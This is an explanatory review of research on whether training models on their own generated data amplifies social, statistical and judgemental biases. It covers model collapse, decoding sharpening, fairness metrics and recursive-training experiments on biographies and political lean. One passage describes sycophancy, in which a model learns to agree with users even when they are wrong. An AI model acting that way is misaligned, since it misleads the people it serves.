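# Does self-generated training data remove or amplify inherited biases?

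## What counts as self-generated data and as inherited bias

Self-generated data is training data produced by the AI model being trained, an earlier version of it or a similar model. It includes text and images, labels that a model assigns to existing material, and games or tasks that a model sets itself. Real data is what people or instruments record from the world. An inherited bias is an error or skew that a model learns from real data, such as a tendency to write about nurses as women. When another model learns from the first model's output, the bias may grow, shrink or stay the same. Researchers disagree about which happens and under what conditions.

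The question has become practical because developers collect much of their training text from the web, where a growing share of the text is written by machines. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took random samples of English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran them through software that looks for signs of AI authorship. Of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs. Many pages in the sample are older than ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. Among pages dated after its release, the share was 35%.

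That second figure needs some care because only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl carry a publication date, and they are not a random subset of the web, according to the methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) reached a similar figure in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, using monthly samples of websites from a different source, the Internet Archive. They classified roughly 35% of websites newly published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. This match is weaker support than it looks because both teams used detectors from the same company, Pangram, and Pew's figure covers everything dated since ChatGPT while the other covers only new sites. The upward trend is more secure, since Pew's detector flagged only about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022.

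Developers collect some model output by accident when they crawl the web for training data, but they also generate it on purpose because it costs less than human writing and gives them control over style and difficulty. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), cites a projection that training sets will use up the stock of public human text around 2028.

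### The training loop

Let D₀ stand for a set of real data and M₀ for a model that learns from it. M₀ generates a dataset S₁. A second model, M₁, learns from S₁, with or without some real data, and generates S₂:

D₀ → M₀ → S₁ → M₁ → S₂ → M₂ → …

In one round, a model generates data and a model then trains on it. One number is enough to track a bias through the loop. Let b₀ be the share of women among the nurses in D₀, and let bₜ be the same share in Sₜ. The dispute is about how bₜ changes as t rises and what value it should have.

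Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) compared two versions of the loop in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, a study of machine-written biographies. In one, every round starts from the same initial model, so an error can pass from round to round only through the data. In the other, each round continues training the previous model, so errors also persist in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

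The amount of real data can also vary, and a single document can mix real and generated text. In one method that Proskurina and her co-authors used, the model continues the opening of a real biography. With an opening of five tokens (words or pieces of words), the text is about 92% machine-written on average, compared with about 38% for an opening of 50 tokens. If the loop includes little or no real data, it can also lead to model collapse, in which the model first loses rare cases and then its output gets worse.

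The kind of self-generated data also matters, because different kinds draw on different information from outside the model. When a model generates synthetic text or images, it composes whole examples, so any skew in the model can enter every part of them. For example, van Duijn and colleagues describe a method named Self-Instruct, in which developers show a model a small set of human-written instructions and prompt it for new tasks, inputs and answers.

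In self-training, a student model learns from labels or answers that a teacher model supplies, often for real inputs. The teacher and student can be the same model. In STaR, for example, a model writes out its reasoning on a problem, keeps the attempts that reach the correct answer, and trains on those. The known answers are a form of grounding, meaning information from outside the model that constrains what it learns from its own output.

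In self-play, a model plays against copies of itself or sets tasks for them. In a board game, the rules determine who won. Outside games, the CURE system trains a model to write both code and tests for that code, without human-written solutions, and bases the reward on the results of running the code against the tests. Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN), despite its name, trains a model to distinguish its own answers from a set of reference answers, so any bias in those references remains in the training data.

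### Three forms of inherited bias

Inherited bias can be statistical, social or judgemental.

A statistical bias is a flaw in what the data covers, and the simplest case is a missing group. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies in 28 occupations and used pronouns to infer each person's gender as one of two categories. They acknowledge that this erases people who fit neither. A model that learned gender only from these labels would have no examples of such people, and using it to generate more biographies would not supply any.

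A social bias is an association of a group with a role or trait, such as women with nursing. In the part of *Bias in Bios* that Proskurina and colleagues used for testing, about 91% of the nurses are women, though the share in the workforce may differ. The data does include some male nurses, so a developer could in principle give them more weight.

A judgemental bias comes from the people who evaluate a model's output. If raters give higher marks to answers that agree with them, a model trained on those marks learns to agree with users even when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. If that model later marks another model's answers, it can pass the preference on. Dolezal and colleagues found that the AI-written sites in their samples had an average positive-sentiment score about twice that of the other sites. They suspect that sycophancy contributed to the difference, but did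 not test this.

### Two targets

A skew is a bias only relative to some standard, called the target. The target may be the world as it is or a norm such as equal treatment, and the choice between them can change whether a skew counts as a bias.

Suppose women are 90% of the nurses in some country, and a model writes biographies of nurses in which 90% are women. Its developer changes the prompts, and the share falls to 70%. This raises the model's bias from zero to 20 percentage points if the target is the actual workforce, but lowers it from 40 points to 20 if the target is an equal split. The right target depends on the use. Someone forecasting who will apply for nursing jobs needs the workforce figure, while a publisher of careers brochures may well prefer the equal split.

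Training data can differ from the world it describes. De-Arteaga and colleagues note, for example, that the people in their online biographies differ demographically from the workforce. A model could therefore reproduce b₀ exactly and still miss both targets.

Norms also differ from one another. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, contrasted two. Demographic parity requires a system to make a favourable decision, such as approving a loan, equally often for each group. Equal opportunity requires this only among the people who merit the decision, here those who would repay. They objected that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by picking qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages matched. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever repayment rates differ between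 groups, whereas equal opportunity always permits one. Similarly, a classifier that recognised every nurse correctly would satisfy equal opportunity even if 90% of the nurses were women, but requiring it to label equal numbers of women and men as nurses would force it to make errors.

### How researchers measure bias

The equal-opportunity gap quantifies the idea of Hardt and his co-authors. For each occupation, it is the difference between groups in the true positive rate, which is the proportion of people in the occupation whom the model places there. The figures below are invented.

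| Occupation | Women recognised | Men recognised | Women's rate | Men's rate | Gap (men minus women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 810 of 900 | 70 of 100 | 90% | 70% | −20 points |
| Surgeon | 120 of 150 | 765 of 850 | 80% | 90% | +10 points |

Averaging the two gaps gives −5 points, which hides most of the problem because the signs partly cancel. *What's in a Name?* (2019), a follow-up to *Bias in Bios*, therefore uses the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared gap. Here it is √((400 + 100) / 2), or about 15.8 points. Proskurina and her co-authors use the same measure, but their scores are not directly comparable with those from *Bias in Bios* because their model only has to choose between the correct occupation and one fixed alternative, such as nurse or physician, whereas the *Bias in Bios* classifiers chose among all 28 occupations.

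In a training loop, the gap can compound an existing imbalance. Men are 10% of the nurses in the table but only 8% of those the model recognises (70 of 880). De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that a group's share shrinks in this way whenever the group is a minority in an occupation and has the lower true positive rate. They also found this pattern in real classifiers. Across the three types they tested, the correlation between an occupation's gender gap and its share of women was between 0.82 and 0.86. Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" lowered it only to between 0.71 and 0.74, so the remaining words still carried information about gender.

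Stereotype-preference tests examine a language model's probabilities directly. CrowS-Pairs, a widely used set, contains pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. An illustrative pair would be "The nurse finished her shift" and "The nurse finished his shift". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence. A model with no overall preference would score about 50%. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the small language model in Proskurina and colleagues' experiments, scored 55.63% on the gender pairs before they trained it further. The score counts slight and strong preferences equally, so a model's bias can grow stronger without changing its score.

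Bias amplification compares a model's output with its own training data. The definition goes back to Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, who studied systems that label what people are doing in photographs. For an activity o and a group g, their bias score is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′),

where c(o, g) counts the images that show group g doing o, and the sum runs over all groups. If the score in the training data is already above an equal share (one half, for two groups) and the score in the model's predictions is higher still, the model has amplified the bias.

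Cooking was their best-known example. Women were the cooks in 66% of the training images that showed cooking, and in 84% of the images that the trained model labelled as cooking, an amplification of 18 points. (The paper's abstract reports this as a rise from 33% to 68%, roughly the gap between women's share and men's.) Cooking was an extreme case. The average amplification was 5 points, and about 46% of the activities showed any. The models are long out of date, and they were trained once on real photographs, not in a loop. The result still matters here because it shows that a single round of ordinary training can exaggerate a skew.

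The measure is limited because it compares the model's output with the training data, which need not match either target. If women did 84% of the cooking in the world, the output would have been accurate but still counted as amplified. The correction that Zhao and colleagues proposed also uses the training data as its reference. It adjusts the predictions to keep each activity's gender ratio close to the ratio in the training images, rather than to reach an equal split. For cooking, it raised men's share of the predictions from 16% to 20%, still well below the 33% in the data.

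### Four views

Proskurina and her co-authors hold that repeated training amplifies bias, with each round strengthening the previous model's associations. Advocates of self-play reply that a model can escape human bias by learning from the outcomes of its own games or tasks, since it then needs no human examples. Others argue that developers who control what a model generates can add missing groups and balance skewed ones, making the new data less biased than the old. A fourth view is that bias drifts over the rounds towards a level determined by the model itself, rather than growing without limit or disappearing.

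## Why training on model output can exaggerate bias

Repeated training on model output is thought to amplify bias because each round can change the data in three ways. A model generates a finite number of examples, so rare ones may be missing. Developers usually make it favour its most probable outputs. And no model fits its training data exactly. Missing examples change a bias in a random direction, while the other two effects can push it in the same direction every round. Most of the theory covers full replacement, in which each model trains only on the previous model's output.

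### Finite sampling

Suppose 0.1% of the people in a set of biographies belong to a small group, and a model has learned this share exactly. The model writes 1,000 new biographies. The chance that none of them describes a member of the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, the next model, trained only on these biographies, gives the group a probability of zero, so the group cannot return. A group that survives one round faces a similar risk in the next. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten.

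The group's expected share is still 0.1%. In the roughly 16% of loops where the group survives ten rounds, its share rises to an average of about 0.6%, which exactly offsets the loops where it has vanished. Sampling alone therefore erases rare cases without favouring any direction.

Biologists call this process genetic drift. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, showed that a minimal learner, retrained on its parent's output, reproduces the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of drift in a finite population. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) had already drawn the comparison for language models, with words in the place of gene variants. If H is the probability that two random draws from the model differ, and each round uses n samples, the expected diversity after t rounds is

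Hₜ = H₀ (1 − 1/n)ᵗ.

With 1,000 samples a round, diversity takes about 690 rounds to halve.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that if a model copies its sample's frequencies exactly, every loop eventually produces a single outcome. The probability of ending on a particular outcome equals its share in the original data. A 70/30 split therefore becomes 100/0 in 70% of loops and 0/100 in the other 30%. Each finished loop is completely skewed, but the first outcome's average share across all loops is still 70%.

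Continuous quantities behave in the same way. Take a bell curve, or Gaussian, with variance σ₀², which might describe the ages of the people in the biographies. In each round the current model generates n values, and the next model is the bell curve with their mean and variance. With the usual unbiased estimate of variance,

σₜ₊₁² = σₜ² Rₜ,

where Rₜ is a random factor that averages 1. After many rounds the variance is σ₀² times a long product of such factors, and a product of this kind usually ends up below 1. If one round multiplies the variance by 1.5 and the next by 0.5, for example, 75% of it remains, even though the two factors average 1. More precisely, the logarithm of Rₜ averages about −1/(n − 1). With 100 values a round, the typical variance falls by about 1% each time, to roughly 36% of its original value after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500.

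The mean also shifts by a random step of typical size σₜ/√n. The steps shrink with the variance, and the curve ends as a narrow spike in an arbitrary place. Shumailov and his co-authors proved that the variance goes to zero with probability 1, as did Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats recursive training in general as this kind of random walk, with step sizes that depend on the sample size.

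Drift is very slow for common groups in large datasets. With a billion independent samples, the share of a group that makes up 30% of the data typically moves by about a thousandth of a percentage point per round. Drift is a real risk for people and facts that appear only a handful of times, however large the dataset. Shumailov and colleagues consider this a question of fairness because improbable events often matter most to marginalised groups. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes one account of collapse in which losing rare modes (small clusters of similar examples) amounts to erasing underrepresented cultures, languages and groups.

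### Sharpening

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding method then chooses one. The simplest method, plain sampling, chooses tokens in proportion to their probabilities. This sometimes produces nonsense. In an example from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), it produced the made-up word "umidauda", apparently as the name of a bird species. Developers therefore tend to use methods that favour probable tokens more strongly. Sharpening is any step that makes common outputs more common than they were in the training data.

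The most familiar control is temperature, T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* described 0.7 as a common choice at the time.

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between two outcomes to the power 1/T. A 70/30 split has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. At a temperature of 0.7, the odds become 2.33^(1/0.7), or about 3.36, which raises the majority's share to 77%. If the next model learns that share and generates at the same temperature, the majority grows again. The table shows the majority's share over four rounds, assuming each model learns its training data perfectly and generates enough examples to make drift negligible.

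| Round | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.9 | Temperature 0.7 | Always the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 70% | 72% | 77% | 100% |
| 2 | 70% | 74% | 85% | 100% |
| 3 | 70% | 76% | 92% | 100% |
| 4 | 70% | 78% | 97% | 100% |

Larger samples do not slow this amplification, and the original majority does not need to be large or meaningful. A 51/49 split, which might be an accident of data collection, becomes about 80/20 after ten rounds at a temperature of 0.7. This calculation simplifies by treating the skew as one choice. In real text, temperature acts on each token in turn, and the gender of a person in a biography can depend on a name, a pronoun and the words before them, so the effect may be larger or smaller.

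Other decoding methods discard unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set whose combined probability passes a threshold, usually between 0.9 and 0.95 according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). If three outcomes have probabilities of 70%, 26% and 4% and the threshold is 0.95, the first two reach 96%, so the third never appears in the output. Xie and Hu (2026) note in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that low temperatures and tight cut-offs remove rare cases from the generated text, which then becomes the next training set.

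Sharpening also makes drift more likely to eliminate a small group from the data. In a choice between the 0.1% group and everyone else, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 cuts the group's share to about 0.005%. The chance that 1,000 new biographies include no one from the group rises from 37% to 95%.

Avoiding sharpening lowers quality, as Alemohammad and colleagues found in image generators. They describe the strength of sharpening with a number λ, where 1 means no sharpening and lower values mean more. In the bell-curve example, the model draws its values from a curve with variance λσₜ² instead of σₜ², so λ = 0.7 leaves about 17% of the variance after five rounds. They then ran the loop on StyleGAN2, which generates faces, and on a model that draws handwritten digits. Without sharpening, the images declined in both quality and diversity, and by the tenth round the digits were illegible. With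 sharpening, the images still looked realistic, but diversity fell faster, and the digits converged towards a single version of each numeral.

### Errors that the model adds

The face generator also developed a flaw unrelated to rare cases or decoding. Alemohammad and his co-authors trained the first StyleGAN2 model on photographs and each later one only on the previous model's images, with no sharpening. A cross-hatched pattern spread over the faces and grew stronger each round. The researchers suspect that the model's architecture causes it. If so, the loop amplified an error that the model itself introduced and that later models learned as if it were part of the data.

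Shumailov and colleagues divide such errors into two types. An expressivity error arises when a model is too simple for its data. If the data has two clusters and the model is a single bell curve, the curve also covers the gap between them. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the next model can fit a single bell curve perfectly. An approximation error comes from the learning procedure and would remain even with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. It can recur in every round, and if it is always in the same direction, it accumulates much as sharpening does.

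Gilestro compared small neural networks with pure drift to test whether their errors smooth or sharpen the data. Two networks that generated sequences tended to smooth it, giving some probability to items they had never seen. They lost diversity more slowly than under pure drift, but they also preserved spurious items. An image generator trained on handwritten digits instead concentrated on its most common outputs, going from thirty modes to one within fifteen rounds. A network can therefore sharpen the data over repeated rounds of training even when the developer uses plain sampling.

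Theoretical work has found another source of error in diffusion models, which produce most AI images. These models start from random noise and remove it step by step. Developers stop them slightly early because the calculations become unstable near the end. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) proves that early stopping is enough to cause a steady drift from the real data, even if every model learns its training data perfectly. Each image keeps a trace of noise, and the next model learns that noise as part of the data and adds a further trace to its own images.

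Their loop mixes a share α of fresh real data into every round. It converges to one limiting distribution, a blend of increasingly blurred copies of the real one. To find out what the blurring removes, they split the distribution into components of increasing degree. Degrees 1 and 2 capture its mean and spread, and higher degrees capture finer structure such as tails and separate clusters. In the limit, a component of degree d keeps a fraction

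α e^(−d t₀/2) / (1 − (1 − α) e^(−d t₀/2))

of its original strength, where t₀ measures how early the process stops. Take t₀ = 0.01 and 10% real data. Components of degree 2 keep 91% of their strength, while those of degree 20 keep 49%. A single round on real data alone would have left 99% and 90%. The fine structure that fades most is also where one would expect a small, distinctive group to appear. As the share of real data approaches zero, everything fades and the limit is plain Gaussian noise.

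It is less clear how much early stopping matters in practice. Over eight rounds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the images lost fine detail, but Khelifa and his co-authors attribute that loss to imperfect learning. Early stopping alone would have added fine-grained noise instead. They also proved that, if there were no other errors, developers could keep the effects of early stopping from compounding by stopping a little later each round.

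*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, studies imperfect learning and derives upper and lower bounds on how far the loop strays from the real data. When the errors are small, an error made m rounds ago has a weight of (1 − α)²ᵐ, where α is the share of fresh real data in each round. With 10% fresh real data, an error from ten rounds ago keeps about 12% of its weight, and with 50% it keeps about a millionth. The lower bound implies that the gap never closes if each new model keeps making errors.

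### Collapse in language models

Shumailov and his co-authors published the best-known experiment on model collapse in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a new dataset as large as the original, which they used to fine-tune the next model. They repeated this process, starting each round from the same pre-trained model.

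The researchers tested each model on real Wikipedia text using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. When they kept no real data, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data each round, performance fell only slightly. In a well-known example from the runs without real data, the ninth-round model was given a passage about medieval church towers and produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models wrote more text that the original model rated as highly probable, but also some that it would almost never have produced. One would expect this if repeated training on model output both narrows the output and adds errors.

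The sample makes the degradation look worse than the scores do. Before fine-tuning, the model had a perplexity of 115 on the same kind of text, so even the degraded models kept most of what they learned from Wikipedia.

A more serious qualification is that the paper's proofs are about random sampling, but its experiment generated text by beam search, which tracks the few most probable continuations (here five) and returns the top one. That is close to always choosing the most likely answer. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) ran a similar loop for nine rounds under six decoding methods, using GPT-2 and a newer small model, SmolLM2. The table shows how perplexity and a score for lexical diversity changed between the model trained on human text and the ninth round. Human text scores 89 for diversity.

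| Decoding method | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-2 diversity | SmolLM2 perplexity | SmolLM2 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 29.3 → 58.6 | 95 → 100 | 13.4 → 14.8 | 91 → 92 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 29.2 → 44.6 | 88 → 25 | 13.4 → 23.7 | 83 → 24 |
| Top-k (k = 50) | 29.3 → 48.4 | 85 → 70 | 13.4 → 19.0 | 83 → 57 |
| Nucleus (0.95) | 29.3 → 49.0 | 92 → 87 | 13.4 → 21.8 | 87 → 47 |
| Beam search | 29.3 → 78.1 | 17 → 11 | 13.4 → 88.9 | 7 → 3 |
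| Always the likeliest token | 29.3 → 82.7 | 1 → 1 | 13.4 → 90.2 | 7 → 3 |

The decoding method determines whether SmolLM2 has a slight loss or a collapse. Drayson and colleagues called the collapse under beam search unrealistic, since developers rarely use that method for open-ended text, and left beam search out of their later experiments. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, conversational systems had largely abandoned it by 2026. Even the mild sharpening from a temperature of 0.9 cut diversity by about 70% in both models.

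Plain sampling, which avoids sharpening, kept GPT-2's output diverse but gave it the highest perplexity of the four random methods. The text's score for similarity to human writing fell from 90 to 7, apparently because the output spread into text that no person would write.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* describes the loss of variance under full replacement as provably inevitable, whatever the model's capacity, but full replacement is an extreme assumption. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis in which Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training. Shumailov's own result with 10% real data is consistent with this.

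### When the output matches the training data

These mechanisms suggest that a skew should stay roughly stable if a model's outputs resemble random draws from its training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2023) proved a theorem based on this idea in *Data Feedback Loops*. They illustrate it with photographs of women who work in healthcare and could be either doctors or nurses, where nothing in the pictures shows which. In the training data, 67% are labeled "nurse". A classifier built for accuracy labels every new photograph "nurse" because that is always the best guess. If there are as many new photographs as old ones, the share labeled "nurse" in the combined dataset rises to 83%. A model that labels a random two-thirds of the new photographs "nurse" keeps the share at 67%, but it is right only about 56% of the time instead of 67%.

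In their version of the loop, the dataset grows in every round by m examples that people label and k that the current model labels. A training method is "uniformly faithful" with error δ if the bias of the model's output differs from that of its training data by at most δ on average, whatever labels the data contains. Provided that δ does not increase as the dataset grows, the total amplification can never exceed

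((m + k) / m) × δ.

If the model supplies half of the new labels, the limit is 2δ, and if it supplies 80%, the limit is 5δ. The limit grows without bound as the human share approaches zero, so the theorem gives no finite limit when the model supplies all of the new labels.

Taori and Hashimoto's first experiment used images of animals and vehicles, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the proportion of images that the classifier labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the classifier supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. These rises are surprisingly small, given that the classifier always chose the most likely label. Taori and Hashimoto explain them with a conjecture from earlier research that a classifier that fits its training set exactly tends to reproduce the proportions of labels among examples it cannot tell apart, as a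 model that samples its labels would.

The result was very different for imSitu, a set of photographs of activities. Zhao and colleagues had already found that models trained on it exaggerate gender skews. Taori and Hashimoto selected the activities with a female majority, where women made up 70% of the people in the data and 90% in the first model's predictions. After 16 rounds, the share of women had risen to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and to 95% when it supplied half. Activities with a male majority also became more male. This supports the amplification view, but 20 points of the 25-to-27-point increase came from the first model, before any model-made labels had entered the data. Since the share could rise by at most 10 more points after that, the experiment cannot show how much the loop would increase the skew of a model that started closer to its training data.

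For text, they fine-tuned GPT-2 to complete sentences and compared nucleus sampling with beam search. They counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive output. The real data averaged 0.1 per text, while the model's average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. Toxic language became less common, appearing in 23% of the real sentences and 14.5% of the first model's. It then stayed level with nucleus sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search. This moved the model further from its data, but many developers would welcome less toxic output, so whether it counts as a growing bias depends on what the model is meant to match.

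Taori and Hashimoto also tried to make beam search more faithful by overfitting the model to its training set. This reduced the final count of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8, but it also made the text less coherent and raised the rate at which the model reproduced memorised training text from 11% to 25%.

### Predicting which rare cases disappear

Early losses of variety are easy to miss. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that standard validation scores stay stable at first even as the model's predictions become less varied. Even a direct count of a rare group can mislead, as Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) found in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. They trained image generators on small pictures of clothing and accessories, mixing real examples with generated ones and adding random noise to some of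 the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had caused the classifier to count images of other items as bags, and it had also made the images of bags less typical. The share of women among generated nurses could hide the same kind of change, because it measures how many there are but not how the text describes them.

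Running the full loop for every possible mixture of real and generated data would take a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues forecast the losses instead. They trained many models for a single round on datasets with different numbers of rare examples and recorded how much of the rare mode each one reproduced. They then calculated the probability of each possible count of rare examples in the next dataset and carried those probabilities forward through six rounds. A loop counted as a failure if the typical rare cases fell below half their original share. In one test, 5% of the real data was rare and each round used 128 examples, 40 of them real. The method predicted that 25.6% of loops would fail, and 26.4% actually did. Datasets this small make sampling losses far more likely than they would be in commercial training.

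They repeated the test with ten types of generator on simple two-dimensional data. For nine of them, the predictions were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, a diffusion model with a standard sampler called DDIM, the predictions were off by 16.4 points because they relied on measurements from a single round, and the model's behaviour kept changing from round to round.

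## Experiments that tracked bias over repeated rounds of training

Most experiments on model collapse measured the quality or variety of a model's output. Fewer measured social or political bias after every round. Proskurina and colleagues published one of the most detailed of these in August 2026. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and biographies from *Bias in Bios*.

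The researchers trained the model once on 27,752 human-written biographies, the same number from each of the 28 occupations. The model then wrote new biographies and trained on those, for five rounds. In the "seeded" version, it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so people had written about half of the resulting text. In the "few-shot" version, it received three real biographies from an occupation as examples and wrote a complete new one. The researchers ran each version in both the recursive loop, which trained the same model further, and the iterative loop, which started afresh every round. In a control, they trained the model repeatedly on the human biographies.

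The table gives the equal-opportunity gap in percentage points. The figures in brackets are percentage scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%.

| Round | Human text again | Seeded, recursive | Few-shot, recursive | Seeded, iterative | Few-shot, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13.2 (42) | 13.2 (42) | 13.2 (42) | 13.2 (42) | 13.2 (42) |
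| 1 | 12.6 (40) | 15.8 (42) | 16.4 (41) | 17.5 (42) | 16.4 (41) |
| 2 | 11.3 (38) | 15.4 (40) | 18.8 (39) | 17.4 (40) | 16.4 (41) |
| 3 | 12.4 (36) | 15.9 (36) | 15.6 (29) | 14.2 (40) | 18.2 (40) |
| 4 | 12.6 (35) | 20.4 (34) | 13.9 (27) | 18.3 (39) | 19.7 (39) |
| 5 | – | 19.4 (32) | 13.5 (25) | 17.9 (39) | 18.9 (37) |

The gap rose in the first round of all four loops, and in three of them it ended about 5 or 6 points above its starting level. In the control, it never exceeded its starting level. The control is needed because repeated training on a narrow set of texts damages a model even when people wrote all of them. Extra training alone cannot explain the wider gap in the seeded recursive model. By round four, that model and the control had received equal amounts of training and had nearly equal MMLU scores, but the recursive model's gap was 20.4 points and the control's was 12.6.

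Some of the changes follow familiar stereotypes. At the start, the model recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses, and after five seeded recursive rounds the gap was 43 points. When the model had to tell attorneys from paralegals, the advantage for male attorneys over female attorneys grew from 21 points to 49.

Other changes look more like noise. In the seeded iterative loop, the gap for nurses was 27, 15, 8, 49 and 12 points in successive rounds. If the round-four gap had been 12 points instead of 49, the overall gap for that round would have been 15.9 points, not 18.3. Proskurina and colleagues report one run of each loop and no error bars, so a difference of two or three points between rounds or loops means little. The difference between the loops and the control is more reliable, because all 20 gaps in the loops are larger than any gap in the control. However, rounds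 of the same loop are not independent.

In the few-shot recursive loop, the gap peaked in round two and then fell almost back to where it started, which does not fit the pattern of growing bias. Over the five rounds, the model's accuracy at identifying occupations dropped from 80% to 72%, and its MMLU score fell to the level of guessing. A gap can close because a model stops telling two occupations apart. If it labels every attorney and every paralegal an attorney, it correctly identifies all the attorneys of both genders, and the gap for attorneys is zero. Something like this may have happened here, because the gap for attorneys fell from 44 points in round two to 0.2 in round five. The model was still biased, since the gap for personal trainers meanwhile grew from 5 points to 32.

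### Does bias rise before quality falls?

Proskurina and colleagues call their result "fairness collapse" and argue that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. The first round supports this, as the gap rose by 2.7 to 4.3 points while MMLU fell by at most 1.6. The later rounds are less clear. In the seeded recursive loop, MMLU lost more than 6 points during rounds two and three while the gap hardly moved, and only then did the gap jump again. In the seeded iterative loop, almost the whole increase came in round one, which looks more like a one-time increase than compounding bias.

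Their other measures give mixed support:

- **Perplexity** improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded recursive loop, which the paper presents as a sign that bias can grow unnoticed. However, the researchers measured it on the text that each model had just trained on, and it improved in the control too, from 16.1 to 12.0.
- **The difference in how well the model predicts men's and women's biographies** grew from 0.093 to 0.106 in the same loop, but also to 0.103 in the control. Most of that change therefore comes from continued training.
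- **CrowS-Pairs** shows no steady trend. The share of stereotypical choices in this loop went from 57.8% to 61.3% in round one and ended at 55.6%.
- **SoFA**, a test of how a model's probabilities for stereotyped statements vary with gender, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 and rose in every round. This is the clearest sign of compounding, though the paper gives no SoFA scores for the control.

A study of larger models suggests that the answer depends on what counts as quality. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested several models, including Llama 3.1-8B, which is 16 times the size of Proskurina's model. In one task, the model continued American news articles, and a classifier labelled each continuation as left-leaning or right-leaning. The test articles were evenly split between the two, so about 50%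 of an unbiased model's continuations should get each label.

The researchers also reduced the share of left-leaning articles in the training data every round, to imitate users who leave a service that works badly for them. This reduction alone would probably push the model to the right, so they ran a comparison with the same reduction but only real articles. Over three rounds, Llama's right-leaning share rose from 56% to 60% with real articles and from 56% to 71% with generated ones. Roughly 4 of the 15 points can therefore be attributed to the reduction in left-leaning articles, and the rest to the generated text.

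Llama's MMLU score fell only from 58.2% to 56.5%, so an evaluator tracking general knowledge would have noticed the bias first. An evaluator reading the output might have noticed worse writing first, because a score for coherent text, on a scale from 0 to 3, dropped from 2.54 to 2.28 in the first round and then levelled off while the bias kept rising. The biographies in Proskurina's experiment may also have deteriorated early. The only example printed in the paper, a dietitian's biography, already ends in stray website boilerplate in its first-round version. On this evidence, bias can rise before a model loses general knowledge, but probably not before its writing gets worse.

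### Political lean

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had already run a similar loop on GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. Their real data were 1,518 news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model continued these articles in blocks of 64 tokens, as in Shumailov's Wikipedia experiment.

GPT-2 leaned to the right before any fine-tuning, with 47% of its articles right-leaning, 48% centrist and about 5% left-leaning. Training on the balanced real articles raised the right-leaning share to 54%, and training on generated articles raised it to a peak of 68% in the sixth round, after which it stabilised. By the tenth round the text was largely incoherent. Perplexity had still improved, because repetitive text is easy to predict. A classifier trained on real journalism may not reliably label the political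 leaning of such text.

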